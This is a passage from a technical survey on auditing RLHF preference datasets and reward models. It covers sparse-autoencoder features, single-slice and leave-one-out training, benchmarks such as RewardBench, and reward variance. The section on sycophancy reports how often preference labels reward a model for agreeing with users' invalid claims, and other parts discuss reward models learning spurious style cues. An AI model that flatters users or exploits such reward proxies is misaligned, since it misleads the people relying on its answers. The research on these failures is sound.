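| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14% | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% | 23% |
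| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of a list | −48% | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% | 13% |
| PRISM | Withholds opinions on controversial topics | −14% | 20% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7% | 10% |

Labels in every dataset favoured direct, on-topic answers, and labels in most datasets favoured structured formatting. The datasets conflict most sharply over refusals. In LMArena, refusing was the strongest predictor of losing. When the team read the pairs with the highest refusal values, they found correct refusals of toxic requests, and voters had overwhelmingly picked the unsafe alternative. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's win rate, but only to about 43%, a smaller effect than one might expect from a dataset partly about harmlessness.

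These two features come from different autoencoders and different prompts. To compare the datasets more closely, the team had GPT-5 mini judge one common list of features on 10,000 random pairs from each. Some features still conflicted in direction. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. An informal tone raised it on LMArena and lowered it more than any other feature on PRISM. A developer who mixes such datasets may give the reward model opposite labels for similar pairs. Movva and colleagues also used the features to find the pairs responsible and relabel some of the LMArena data.

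Not every description fits this pattern. One LMArena feature is described as marking responses that produce explicit or erotic content instead of refusing, but it changes the win rate by only 1%. At least one description in this group probably misses part of what activates its feature.

An average effect can also hide disagreement among annotators. In Community Alignment, using prose instead of lists has the most negative effect on whether a response is chosen, but when Movva and colleagues let the coefficient vary by annotator, they estimated that 18% of annotators prefer prose. A reward model that gives every response a single score will tend to learn the majority's preference.

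### Questions with a right answer

Before training the autoencoders, Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) did the same in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, because the main criterion on such prompts is whether the answer is correct, which these methods probably can't detect. A right and a wrong solution can have almost identical embeddings.

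None of the features that Movva and colleagues list for their seven datasets concerns accuracy, though this doesn't show that annotators ignored it. An auditor can use the method to learn a lot about style, refusals and subject matter, but needs other data, such as correctness ratings or pairs with known answers, to tell whether a dataset teaches factuality.

By contrast, a feature for coherent, fluent language is active in 10% of pairs in Tulu 3 and raises the win rate by 43%, the largest effect in that dataset. So at least one fairly recent data mix still contains enough badly written responses to make up a fluency slice.

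### Other ways to find the features

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) tries to recover principles from preference labels. This reverses constitutional AI, in which developers write principles and a model labels pairs by following them. The first step uses a language model instead of embeddings. The model reads one labelled pair at a time and proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program then clusters similar rules and keeps one from each cluster. Next, a model applies each remaining rule to the pairs, and the program discards rules that are relevant to fewer than 10% of them or don't help to reproduce the labels.

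To test the surviving principles, Findeis and colleagues had a model use them to label unseen pairs. This test isn't very informative on ordinary human labels, because GPT-4o agrees with those labels about as often without the principles. So they reversed all the labels and ran the method again. GPT-4o matched 66% of unseen reversed labels when given principles derived from 65 reversed pairs, compared with 27% without them. With 324 pairs, the figures were 61% and 34%.

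Movva and colleagues compared the two methods by taking the top ten features from each on five datasets. Of the 50 features from their SAE method, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI, which missed both the unsafe preferences and the preference for formatting in LMArena. Inverse Constitutional AI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. When one regression included both sets of features there, eight of its ten remained significant, compared with four of the SAE method's ten. The two methods take little enough compute to run together, but only the SAE method describes measurable preferences.

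Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, applied it to the differences between chosen and rejected responses in 550,000 pairs and used each direction as a small reward model. With representations from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model, one direction agreed with 96% of test labels about humour, compared with 69% for a single scoring layer trained on all the pairs. The 96% is inflated because it is the best result among 100 directions on the same test pairs, but luck alone is unlikely to produce a figure that high.

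The directions PCA finds in the differences between chosen and rejected responses depend little on the labels. Reversing a pair's label flips the sign of its difference vector (chosen minus rejected), which shifts the average but otherwise leaves the directions of greatest variation unchanged. PCA therefore finds directions along which preferences can be measured, but an auditor needs the labels to learn which way annotators leaned along each one.

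Principal components are also hard to name. Wedgwood and colleagues compared methods on 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM, using the choices of three language-model judges as labels.

| Method (32 features each) | Features with a description that passed testing | AUC across the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on differences | 4 | 0.63–0.67 |
| SAE on differences | 18 | 0.61–0.66 |
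| PCA or SAE on a network trained to predict the choices | 0–6 | 0.81–0.84 |

The network in the last row took the prompt as well as both responses as input. Its large advantage suggests that choices depend heavily on combinations of features and prompts, which a model that adds up separate effects can't represent.

Wedgwood and colleagues also found that language-model judges and people have different preferences, which matters because language models now label many preference datasets. All three judges favoured responses built on concrete structures and measurable processes, while human annotators tended to favour flexibility and uncertainty. On Reddit threads about legal and academic advice, GPT-5.1 agreed with the users' votes only about 30% of the time. It favoured longer, more formal academic advice and marked down replies that pointed to outside resources. Replacing human labels with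 a model's can therefore reverse what a reward model learns from the same pairs.

### Why a coefficient is not a reason

All these coefficients are correlations. Suppose annotators care only about accuracy and choose the more accurate response 75% of the time. Suppose also that headings mostly come from a stronger model, so that when only one response has headings, it is the more accurate one in 80% of pairs. The response with headings then wins

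0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65%

of the time. The change in win rate is +30%, although no annotator cared about headings, and controlling for length would not remove it.

A reward model trained on these pairs can learn to reward headings, just as the toy model learned to reward length. If it could detect accuracy reliably, headings would add no information, and with enough data their weight would shrink towards zero. But if headings are almost the only difference it can detect between the two answers, rewarding them is the best available way to fit the labels. The risk is greatest when an accidental feature is easier to detect than the quality annotators had in mind.

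Sustainability in Community Alignment is probably a real case. The −34% apparently reflects annotators rejecting irrelevant advice. For example, one rejected response to a beginner who wanted help building a website began with the environmental impact of the user's online presence and recommended a host that runs on renewable energy. Dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators placed themselves at the political centre or left. A reward model could still learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, including in answers to people who ask about it.

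An auditor could test whether a feature caused the choices by rewriting responses so that only this feature changes and collecting new labels. Scoring the same rewrites with a trained reward model would show whether the model learned to use the feature. Researchers have also started using SAE features to predict the effects of training, which is a harder test of whether the correlations matter.

### Do the labels favour sycophancy?

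Agreement with the user is especially hard to interpret, because annotators may choose a response for agreeing with the user or because the user was right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and Community Alignment, and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. They used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each claim was valid and to rate every response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

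| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Equal | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| LMArena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the preference for agreement as weak, partly because so many pairs are ties. When one response was more agreeable than the other, it won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and LMArena, and 52% in Community Alignment. On the scale that Movva and colleagues use, which also leaves out pairs without a difference, 59% is a change in win rate of about +18%. This is close to the effect of formatting in LMArena, although the sycophancy figures are raw counts with no control for length.

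Cases where agreement was wrong matter more. In pairs where exactly one response agreed inappropriately, that response won 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in LMArena and 50% in Community Alignment. Responses that made the opposite mistake, wrongly challenging a valid claim when the other response did not, fared worse. They lost 74% of the time in LMArena and about 60% in the other two datasets.

Breaking the gap down by type of claim gives a less tidy picture:

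| User's claim | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Their conclusion fits HH-RLHF better than LMArena, where invalid moral and interpersonal claims have the largest gap of any slice they report. Some slices contain little more than 100 pairs, so the individual figures are uncertain.

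The grader matched human judgments on about 92% of 398 test examples, but it was less reliable on the preference data. When two other language models graded many of the same pairs, agreement between graders on which response was more validating was only fair to moderate (kappa of 0.29 to 0.41). All three still found a positive gap in every dataset. Random grading errors tend to shrink such gaps, so the real preference for agreement may be somewhat stronger than measured.

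The evidence supports a modest version of what Sharma and colleagues proposed. Labels in two of the three datasets favour agreement, some of it unwarranted. A model that can't tell which claims are valid could learn to agree in general, even from labels that reward agreement only with valid claims. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these labels, so they did not measure how much sycophancy the labels produce.

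They did find other sources of sycophancy. In a separate experiment, they trained a small Llama policy by reinforcement learning, with a language model as judge and no preference pairs. Grading rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness led to about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that emphasised the opposite. An auditor who finds a sycophantic policy therefore can't assume that its preference data caused the sycophancy.

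### Reward models with named features inside

Some researchers build nameable features into the reward model so they can inspect what the model learned as well as what the labels favour. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) uses SAEs trained on a language model's internal activations. It selects the 128 features active more often on chosen responses than on rejected ones, and the 128 with the opposite pattern. A small network then scores a response based on how strongly the language model's representation of it points in each of these 256 feature directions.

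This model, trained on about 1,000 examples, was more accurate than four other kinds of reward model on pairs built from TruthfulQA, and more accurate than most of them on two safety datasets. The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because text embeddings capture factual accuracy poorly, and a language model's internal activations may carry more of that information. But the small network can combine the features in complicated ways, so knowing their names doesn't fully explain a score.

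Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, use a simpler formula. They train an SAE on activations from the middle layer of a Llama model, remove the later layers, and train a reward model on 80,000 preference pairs with

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … 

where each z is a feature's activation and each w is a weight learned from the pairs. A feature that responds to calculations and programming, for instance, received a positive weight. Changing a weight by hand affects only responses in which that feature is active. When the team adjusted the weights of safety-related features, scores on the targeted data shifted as intended and scores on the original data barely moved.

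Interpreting such a model still takes a lot of work. The 8-billion-parameter version has about 65,000 features, with 192 active for each response, so a score is the sum of many small terms. GPT-4o wrote the feature descriptions, and features that rarely activate have none. The weights also reflect the whole training set, so linking a weight to a particular slice requires training on different slices and comparing the results.

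## Training reward models on one slice at a time and with one slice left out

The most direct way to find out what a slice teaches is to train reward models with and without it and compare their scores. An auditor can train on the slice alone to see what it is enough to teach, or leave out only that slice to see what the remaining data can't teach. The results often differ because slices overlap in what they teach.

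### Controls

Slices usually differ in size. The helpful part of HH-RLHF has about 117,000 training pairs and the harmless part about 43,000, so a model trained on the helpful part might score higher because it had more training data. To rule this out, the auditor can sample the same number of pairs from each slice and train for the same number of steps. When leaving a slice out, the auditor can compare the result with a model trained after removing the same number of random pairs.

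Two runs on identical data also end with different scores, because the scoring layer starts from random values and the pairs arrive in a different order. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. With one run per condition, the difference between two conditions has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a two-point effect could easily be due to chance. Averaging five runs per condition reduces that standard deviation to 0.6 points.

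The test should report each skill separately, since a gain in one can hide a loss in another. It should also come from outside the dataset, because the toy reward model that learned to reward length would have scored 100% on held-out pairs collected the same way as its training data.

### Tests divided by skill

*RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark for reward models, contains pairs for chat, reasoning and safety. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts in six domains.

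| Domain | Prompts | What separates the right response from the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors, as judged by two language models that had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Maths | 183 | Correct answer |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as the request warrants |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the actual question rather than a slightly altered one |
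| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers, such as a colour of the rainbow |

In every domain except Ties, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25%. In Ties, a model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and it gets extra credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. The benchmark has domains for factuality, instruction following and harmlessness, but not for fluency.

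Some domains are small. An accuracy of 40% on the 160 instruction-following prompts has a standard error of almost four points, so an auditor should compare two reward models prompt by prompt, not only by their totals.

RM-Bench uses pairs of responses covering chat, maths, code and safety, so guessing gives 50%. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), it tests whether reward models notice subtle changes in content and resist style biases. In its easy pairs the better response also has the more attractive style, in its normal pairs the styles match, and in its hard pairs the worse response has the more attractive style. A model that mostly rewards style therefore does well on the easy pairs and falls below 50% on the hard ones.

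Scores from different papers aren't always comparable. Liu and colleagues report in the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper that INF-ORM, a public 70-billion-parameter reward model, gets 54% of the hard pairs right, while Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 45% in *Think Twice*. Differences between slices are often smaller than this nine-point gap.

### Helpful, harmless and mixed reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova ran the clearest single-slice experiment. They trained each of six small language models, three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, as a reward model separately on the helpful part of HH-RLHF, on the harmless part, and on both together. They used three random seeds for each combination, which produced 54 reward models, all trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. They tested the models on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. The table gives average accuracy on some of the 25 tasks.

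| Task | Chance | Helpful only | Harmless only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval easy: strong model against weak | 50 | 87.4 | 17.8 | 88.4 |
| LLMBar: wrong answer to a similar question | 50 | 23.5 | 74.3 | 21.4 |
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 50 | 49.6 | 50.1 | 48.7 |
| Factuality | 25 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 27.2 |
| Precise instruction following | 25 | 23.3 | 26.3 | 22.6 |
| Maths | 25 | 39.8 | 35.1 | 40.1 |
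| Focus | 25 | 20.6 | 37.3 | 18.8 |
| Dangerous requests, should refuse | 50 | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| XSTest, should refuse | 50 | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| XSTest, should respond | 50 | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |

Reward models trained only on the helpfulness data almost never scored a refusal of a dangerous request above an answer, while those trained only on the harmlessness data almost always did.

The choice of slice has little effect on factuality or precise instruction following, because no version of the reward model learned much of either. Random guessing on the 475 factuality prompts would usually score within four points of 25%. The helpful-only and mixed averages fall in that range, and the harmless-only average is slightly above it. HH-RLHF may contain few pairs that teach accuracy, or these models may be too weak to learn it from those pairs.

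The harmless-only models did better than the helpful-only ones on the Focus and LLMBar tasks, which contain attractive responses that don't answer the question. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to superficially helpful answers. A simpler explanation is that the two kinds of model use the same feature with opposite signs, since on AlpacaEval and LLMBar one tends to score far above 50% where the other scores far below it. Length is an obvious candidate, because chosen responses tend to be longer than rejected ones in the helpful part of HH-RLHF and shorter in the harmless part. A harmless-only model that prefers short, plain text would pick the weak model's answer on AlpacaEval and avoid the elaborate wrong answer on LLMBar without being robust. Repeating the experiment on pairs of roughly equal length would test this explanation.

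### Does mixing the slices do harm?

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the two objectives interfere, because the mixed models often did worse than the better of the two specialised ones. On the 17 tasks they class as tests of helpfulness, the mixed models did only slightly worse than the helpful-only models, averaging about 50% compared with about 51%. The gap was larger on the eight harmlessness tasks, where the mixed models averaged about 61% and the harmless-only models about 71%.

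The unequal sizes of the slices explain some of this. Tanwar and Atanasova report no step to equalise them, so nearly three-quarters of the mixed data came from the helpful slice, and a model trained on the mix should resemble one trained on the helpful slice alone.

The mixed models also did best on XSTest, apparently because learning when to refuse took both slices. A reward model that always preferred refusals would get all of XSTest's dangerous prompts right and none of its safe ones, for an average of 50%. The harmless-only models averaged 52% and the helpful-only models 51%, so neither could do much more than apply one preference to every prompt. The mixed models averaged 75%. The averages on RM-Bench's safety pairs were similar, at 54%, 50% and 71% respectively.

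To measure what mixing preserves, Tanwar and Atanasova define retention:

retention = share of the responses that at least one specialised model scored correctly and that the mixed model also scored correctly

Average retention was 0.57 on the helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on the harmlessness tasks. It was highest on ordinary instruction-following pairs (0.96 on the hard AlpacaEval set) and on refusals of offensive requests (0.87). It was lowest on the LLMBar tasks, at around 0.24 for three of them.

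These averages are low partly because a specialised model gets some items right by luck, and the mixed model won't reliably repeat those guesses. If the mixed model's correct answers were independent of the specialised models', its retention would equal its accuracy. Its average accuracy was 0.50 on the helpfulness tasks and 0.61 on the harmlessness tasks, only slightly below its retention. Retention on factuality was 0.40, which partly reflects lucky guesses that the mixed model did not repeat. A better measure would count only the items that a specialised model gets right with all three seeds.

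The mixed models' scores were also closer to zero than those of the specialised models, even where the mixed models kept the correct ranking.

### Shared neurons

To look for the source of the interference, Tanwar and Atanasova identified the 10% of neurons (individual units in a network's layers) that were most active on each kind of data. Setting these neurons to zero in a harmless-only model lowered its accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points. Doing the same in a helpful-only model lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by seven points and raised accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about five.

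About half of the neurons in the two groups combined belonged to both, compared with 30% for random groups spread across the layers in the same way. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons that belonged to only one group lowered it by about one point or less. The comparison is somewhat unfair because, if the two groups are equally large, there are about twice as many shared neurons as neurons unique to either group.

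In a more informative test, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialised model into the mixed model and checked whether the two changes moved accuracy in the same direction (+1) or in opposite directions (−1). The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.38 for random neurons, and −0.04 on helpfulness tasks, compared with +0.09 for random neurons. The two slices therefore seem to have trained some of the same neurons to do incompatible things, but nearly all the evidence comes from eight tasks about refusing.

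An auditor can't tell from these neurons which pairs caused the conflict, but the finding explains why the effects of two slices might not add up. If both slices rely on the same neurons, training on one changes what the model can learn from the other.

### Would larger models behave the same way?

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the largest SmolLM2 model has 1.7 billion parameters. Tanwar and Atanasova tested each specialised model on HH-RLHF validation pairs from its own part of the dataset, and the mixed models on pairs from both parts. The accuracy figures suggest that the interference depends heavily on model size.

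| Base model | Helpful only | Harmless only | Mixed | Approximate loss from mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 70.3 | 70.6 | 64.4 | 6 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 72.8 | 72.3 | 68.5 | 4 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 74.5 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 1 |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3 | 72.0 | 68.2 | 3 |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1 | 72.1 | 64.7 | 5 |

In the SmolLM2 family, the loss nearly disappears at 1.7 billion parameters. Average retention on harmlessness tasks also rises with model size, from 0.53 to 0.65 to 0.73. GPT-2 shows no such trend, though results for the mixed GPT-2 large models varied a lot between seeds. A modern 8-billion-parameter reward model may not show the interference seen in GPT-2, but one model family with three sizes is limited evidence.

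Small models can also pass a test for the wrong reason. One RewardBench task pairs human-written maths solutions with incorrect ones from a language model. The mixed GPT-2 medium models got 90% of these pairs right, and the mixed SmolLM2 1.7B models got 54%. GPT-2 medium can't check mathematics, so it was almost certainly responding to some difference in style between human and machine solutions. A weak reward model's "reasoning" score may therefore not measure reasoning at all.

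Small model size alone doesn't explain the near-chance factuality scores. Liu and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model based on Qwen3 on their 26 million curated pairs, and it scored 58% on the same factuality test. Tanwar and Atanasova's largest models, with almost three times as many parameters, scored between 34% and 37%. Qwen3 is a stronger starting point than SmolLM2, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the data, but a small model can learn a good deal about factuality from suitable pairs.

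Large effects are most likely to carry over to stronger models. For example, a reward model of any size will score refusals higher if it is trained only on pairs where the refusal is the preferred response. Comparisons with smaller differences, especially those near chance, need to be repeated on stronger models.

### One reward model for each public dataset

Liu and colleagues ran a much broader single-slice comparison in which each slice was an entire dataset. They trained one Bradley–Terry reward model on each of about 40 public preference datasets and another on all of them together, then tested every model on seven benchmarks. The benchmarks included RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 everyday scenarios, and PPE, which includes a test of agreement with human preferences.

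| Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE, human preference | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference mix for OLMo 2 1B | 84.2 | 66.7 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 63.1 | 69.4 |
| All datasets combined | 79.5 | 65.8 | 70.2 | 73.7 | 65.5 | 68.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 85.0 | 64.7 | 71.8 | 68.2 | 64.4 | 68.8 |
| Tulu 3 (8B mix) | 82.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 | 72.4 | 63.9 | 68.7 |
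| HelpSteer2 | 83.7 | 56.8 | 66.3 | 59.8 | 61.5 | 63.6 |
| LMArena (100,000 votes) | 74.5 | 52.2 | 58.4 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 61.7 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 78.5 | 50.6 | 64.9 | 57.7 | 58.1 | 61.6 |
| HH-RLHF, harmless and red-team data | 51.3 | 31.3 | 56.3 | 36.1 | 41.9 | 44.8 |

The model trained only on the harmless part of HH-RLHF agreed with human preferences 42% of the time, which is below chance and more than ten points behind the next-lowest slice. This fits with Tanwar and Atanasova's harmless-only models, which preferred the weaker answer on ordinary instructions, and with the finding by Chehbouni and colleagues that many chosen responses in that part are confused or unhelpful. But the XSTest results show that the harmless slice contributes something when combined with helpful pairs, so training on one slice alone can badly underrate data that was meant to be mixed.

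The LMArena model agreed with human preferences more often than any other (69.4%) but did poorly on RM-Bench. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena's annotators tend to prefer formatted responses and reject refusals. RM-Bench includes pairs in which the worse answer has good formatting, and prompts that a model should refuse. The annotators' preferences would therefore explain both results, though Liu and colleagues don't break the scores down far enough to confirm it.

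Two of the datasets, both published by RLHFlow, appear to differ mainly in whether they include safety data. The model trained with safety data scored nine points higher on RM-Bench and almost six points higher on RewardBench, both of which test safety. It scored slightly lower on PPE's test of correctness and on JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. We would expect this pattern if slices taught separable skills.

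Liu and colleagues also report that combining every dataset gave a lower average (68.9) than the best single dataset (69.4). The gap is too small to mean much. In another experiment, they trained reward models on three subsets of preference data with similar contents, and the averages differed by up to 0.6 points. By that measure, the top five entries in their ranking are roughly tied. Still, adding dozens of other datasets brought no visible benefit over one good mix.

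The comparison also lacks the other controls. The datasets differ greatly in size, each model made one pass through its data, and the table gives one result per dataset. Some of the datasets also share pairs, so it is unsurprising that UltraFeedback and Tulu 3 have nearly identical averages. The ranking is useful for choosing a dataset to train on, but it is a poor guide to how much a reward model learns per pair from each dataset.

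### Leaving one dataset out

Jiao and colleagues instead left out one dataset at a time, and they used a different kind of reward model. Their generative model reads two responses, writes an analysis of the aspects that matter most, reconsiders, and then names the better response. They trained it by reinforcement learning on a mix of four datasets, rewarding it for agreeing with the labels, and then repeated the training with each dataset removed in turn. The table shows the change in score compared with training on all four.

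| Dataset removed | RewardBench (14B) | RM-Bench (14B) | RMB (14B) | RMB (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Preference, 80,000 pairs | −0.8 | −0.8 | −5.0 | −5.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | −0.6 | −1.5 | −4.4 | −3.8 |
| Math-Step-DPO, 10,000 pairs | −0.6 | −0.9 | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs, 8,000 pairs | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.6 |

Every run lasted 400 steps of 128 prompts each, or about 51,000 prompts. The mix contains more prompts than that even without HelpSteer3, so removing a dataset changed the composition of the training data but not the amount of training. The four effects on RMB have the same order at both model sizes.

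The Skywork dataset was the only one with safety data, and Jiao and colleagues take the five-point drop on RMB as confirmation that explicit safety training is essential for harmlessness. Their figures don't isolate the effect of safety data, because the Skywork dataset also covers instruction following and reasoning. Removing HelpSteer3, which they describe as general-purpose, caused nearly as large a drop.

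A rough calculation also casts doubt on the safety explanation. RMB weights helpfulness and harmlessness equally, so if the entire loss came from harmlessness, accuracy there must have fallen by 10 points. RewardBench averages safety with three other categories. Its total fell by 0.8 points, so if the other three held steady, safety fell by only 3.2. The two benchmarks use different prompts, so their results could differ, but a simpler explanation is that accuracy on RMB's helpfulness half fell somewhat too. Separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores on RMB for the reduced mix would show which explanation is right.

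*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of leaving out entire kinds of training data. It used reinforcement learning to train one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model both to answer questions and to judge answers. The training data combined preference pairs, maths and coding problems, and open-ended instructions. Without preference pairs, the model scored 62% on RewardBench, not far above the untrained base model's 57%. Models trained on any mix that included them scored about 85%. Leaving out the preference pairs gave a decisive result because no other data in the mix could replace them.

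### Dividing credit between slices

Suppose a reward model scores 50% on a factuality test when trained without slices A and B, 70% when trained with either one alone, and 72% with both. The two slices might contain different pairs that teach the same thing.

Leaving out A lowers the score from 72 to 70, so A's estimated contribution is two points. The same is true of B. An auditor using only this design would conclude that neither slice matters much to factuality, although removing both would lower the score by 22 points. Training on each slice alone gives an estimate of 20 points per slice, for a total of 40, nearly twice the actual gain of 22.

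The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, avoids both errors. It imagines adding the slices one at a time, records how much the score rises when each one arrives, and averages over every possible order:

- If A comes first, A adds 20 points and B then adds 2.
- If B comes first, B adds 20 points and A then adds 2.

Each slice gets (20 + 2) / 2 = 11 points, and the two values add up to the total gain of 22.

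The XSTest results show the opposite situation, in which slices improve the score much more together than separately. Taking 50% as the score with no training, the helpful part of HH-RLHF alone added 1.4 points to the average of the two XSTest tasks, and the harmless part alone added 2.2. Together they added 25. Training on one slice at a time would make both parts look unimportant. Leaving one out attributes 22.8 points to the helpful part and 23.6 to the harmless part, which counts the same improvement almost twice. The Shapley values are 12.1 and 12.9.

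A Shapley value measures a slice's fair share of the credit, which is useful for deciding how much to pay each supplier, but it doesn't predict what will happen if someone deletes the slice. Deleting A in the first example loses only two points, although A's Shapley value is 11. Anyone deciding whether to drop a slice needs the leave-one-out result, and anyone deciding which of several datasets to buy first may care more about the result of training on each one alone.

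Averaging a slice's effect over every order in which the slices can be added also takes many training runs. Two slices require four conditions, counting the untrained one, but ten slices require 1,024, and each condition needs several seeds. An auditor can average over a random sample of orders instead, but the estimate will be noisier. When only a few slices seem to overlap, it takes fewer runs to remove the suspected duplicates together and check whether the score falls by much more than the sum of the drops from removing each one alone.

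### From the reward model's score to the policy

Developers mostly care about the policy, which experiments on data mixes for DPO test directly. For explicit reward models, the evidence supports only a weak version of the claim that a high score on, say, factuality means a more factual policy.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies. Liu and colleagues found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently improve scores on other benchmarks.

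Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to do better, and its scores correlate strongly with results in best-of-N sampling, where the policy writes several responses and the reward model picks one. They call the benchmark a helpful signal for policies trained with PPO, except that a reward model built from a different family of language models than the policy can produce a much worse policy, even if it tops the leaderboard.

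Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies against four reward models. The last two columns give each policy's average score on four tests of general instruction following.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Earlier Skywork model, Llama 8B | 71.8 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
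| Earlier Skywork model, Gemma 27B | 75.3 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | 75.5 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 84.1 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The reward models rank in the same order in all three columns. The two in the middle are only 0.2 points apart on RewardBench 2, but the Llama policies trained on them differ by almost four points. The weakest reward model improved the Qwen policy by almost six points but left the Llama policy worse off than supervised fine-tuning alone, even though the reward model was itself built on Llama.

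Lu and colleagues trained two reward models on the same five preference datasets. The first gave each response a score in the usual way and reached 79.7% on RewardBench. The second wrote out scores for several responses at once and reached 83.6%. A Qwen policy trained with the first fell from 41.6 to 36.4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, while one trained with the second scored 42.2. Yet the first reward model was nine points better than the second on RewardBench's hard chat pairs, the category closest to AlpacaEval in content, and 18 points worse on safety. In this instance, choosing the reward model with the higher accuracy in the closest category would have produced the policy that did worse on AlpacaEval.

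Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a theoretical reason for such results. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks responses. Policy training also depends on how far apart their scores are, which Razin and colleagues measure with the reward variance:

reward variance = average of (score − mean score)² over responses the policy itself would write

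If the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same score, training has little to tell it which ones to make more likely. The team proved that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is averaged over the training prompts for the starting policy. Making it 1,000 times smaller raises this minimum time tenfold.

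Suppose a policy writes three responses to a prompt equally often, each better than the last. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. It ranks all three correctly, but its reward variance is only about 0.00007. A second model scores them 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8. It gets one of the three pairwise comparisons wrong, but its variance is about 0.096, roughly 1,400 times larger. If other prompts behave the same way, the minimum training time is about 11 times as long with the first model. If most of that model's score range covers responses this policy rarely writes, such as nonsense, multiplying all its scores by a constant would hide the problem without fixing it.

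Razin and colleagues also proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower at improving a policy than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The proof covers a simplified policy in which every response has its own adjustable probability, and it shows only that such cases exist. Their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the general theory. In some, a substitute reward model with higher variance trained a better policy than the true reward did.

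The same reward model's scores can vary widely for one policy and little for another, which may be why the weakest reward model in Liu and colleagues' experiment helped Qwen and not Llama. A reward model trained on a slice of harmlessness pairs, for example, may separate refusals sharply from compliant answers, but if the starting policy almost never refuses, nearly all its responses will get similar low scores and the policy will learn slowly. To predict a slice's effect on a particular policy, the auditor should sample responses from that policy for each skill, then measure how accurately the reward model ranks them and how much its scores vary.

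## Tracing a reward model's errors to individual pairs with influence functions

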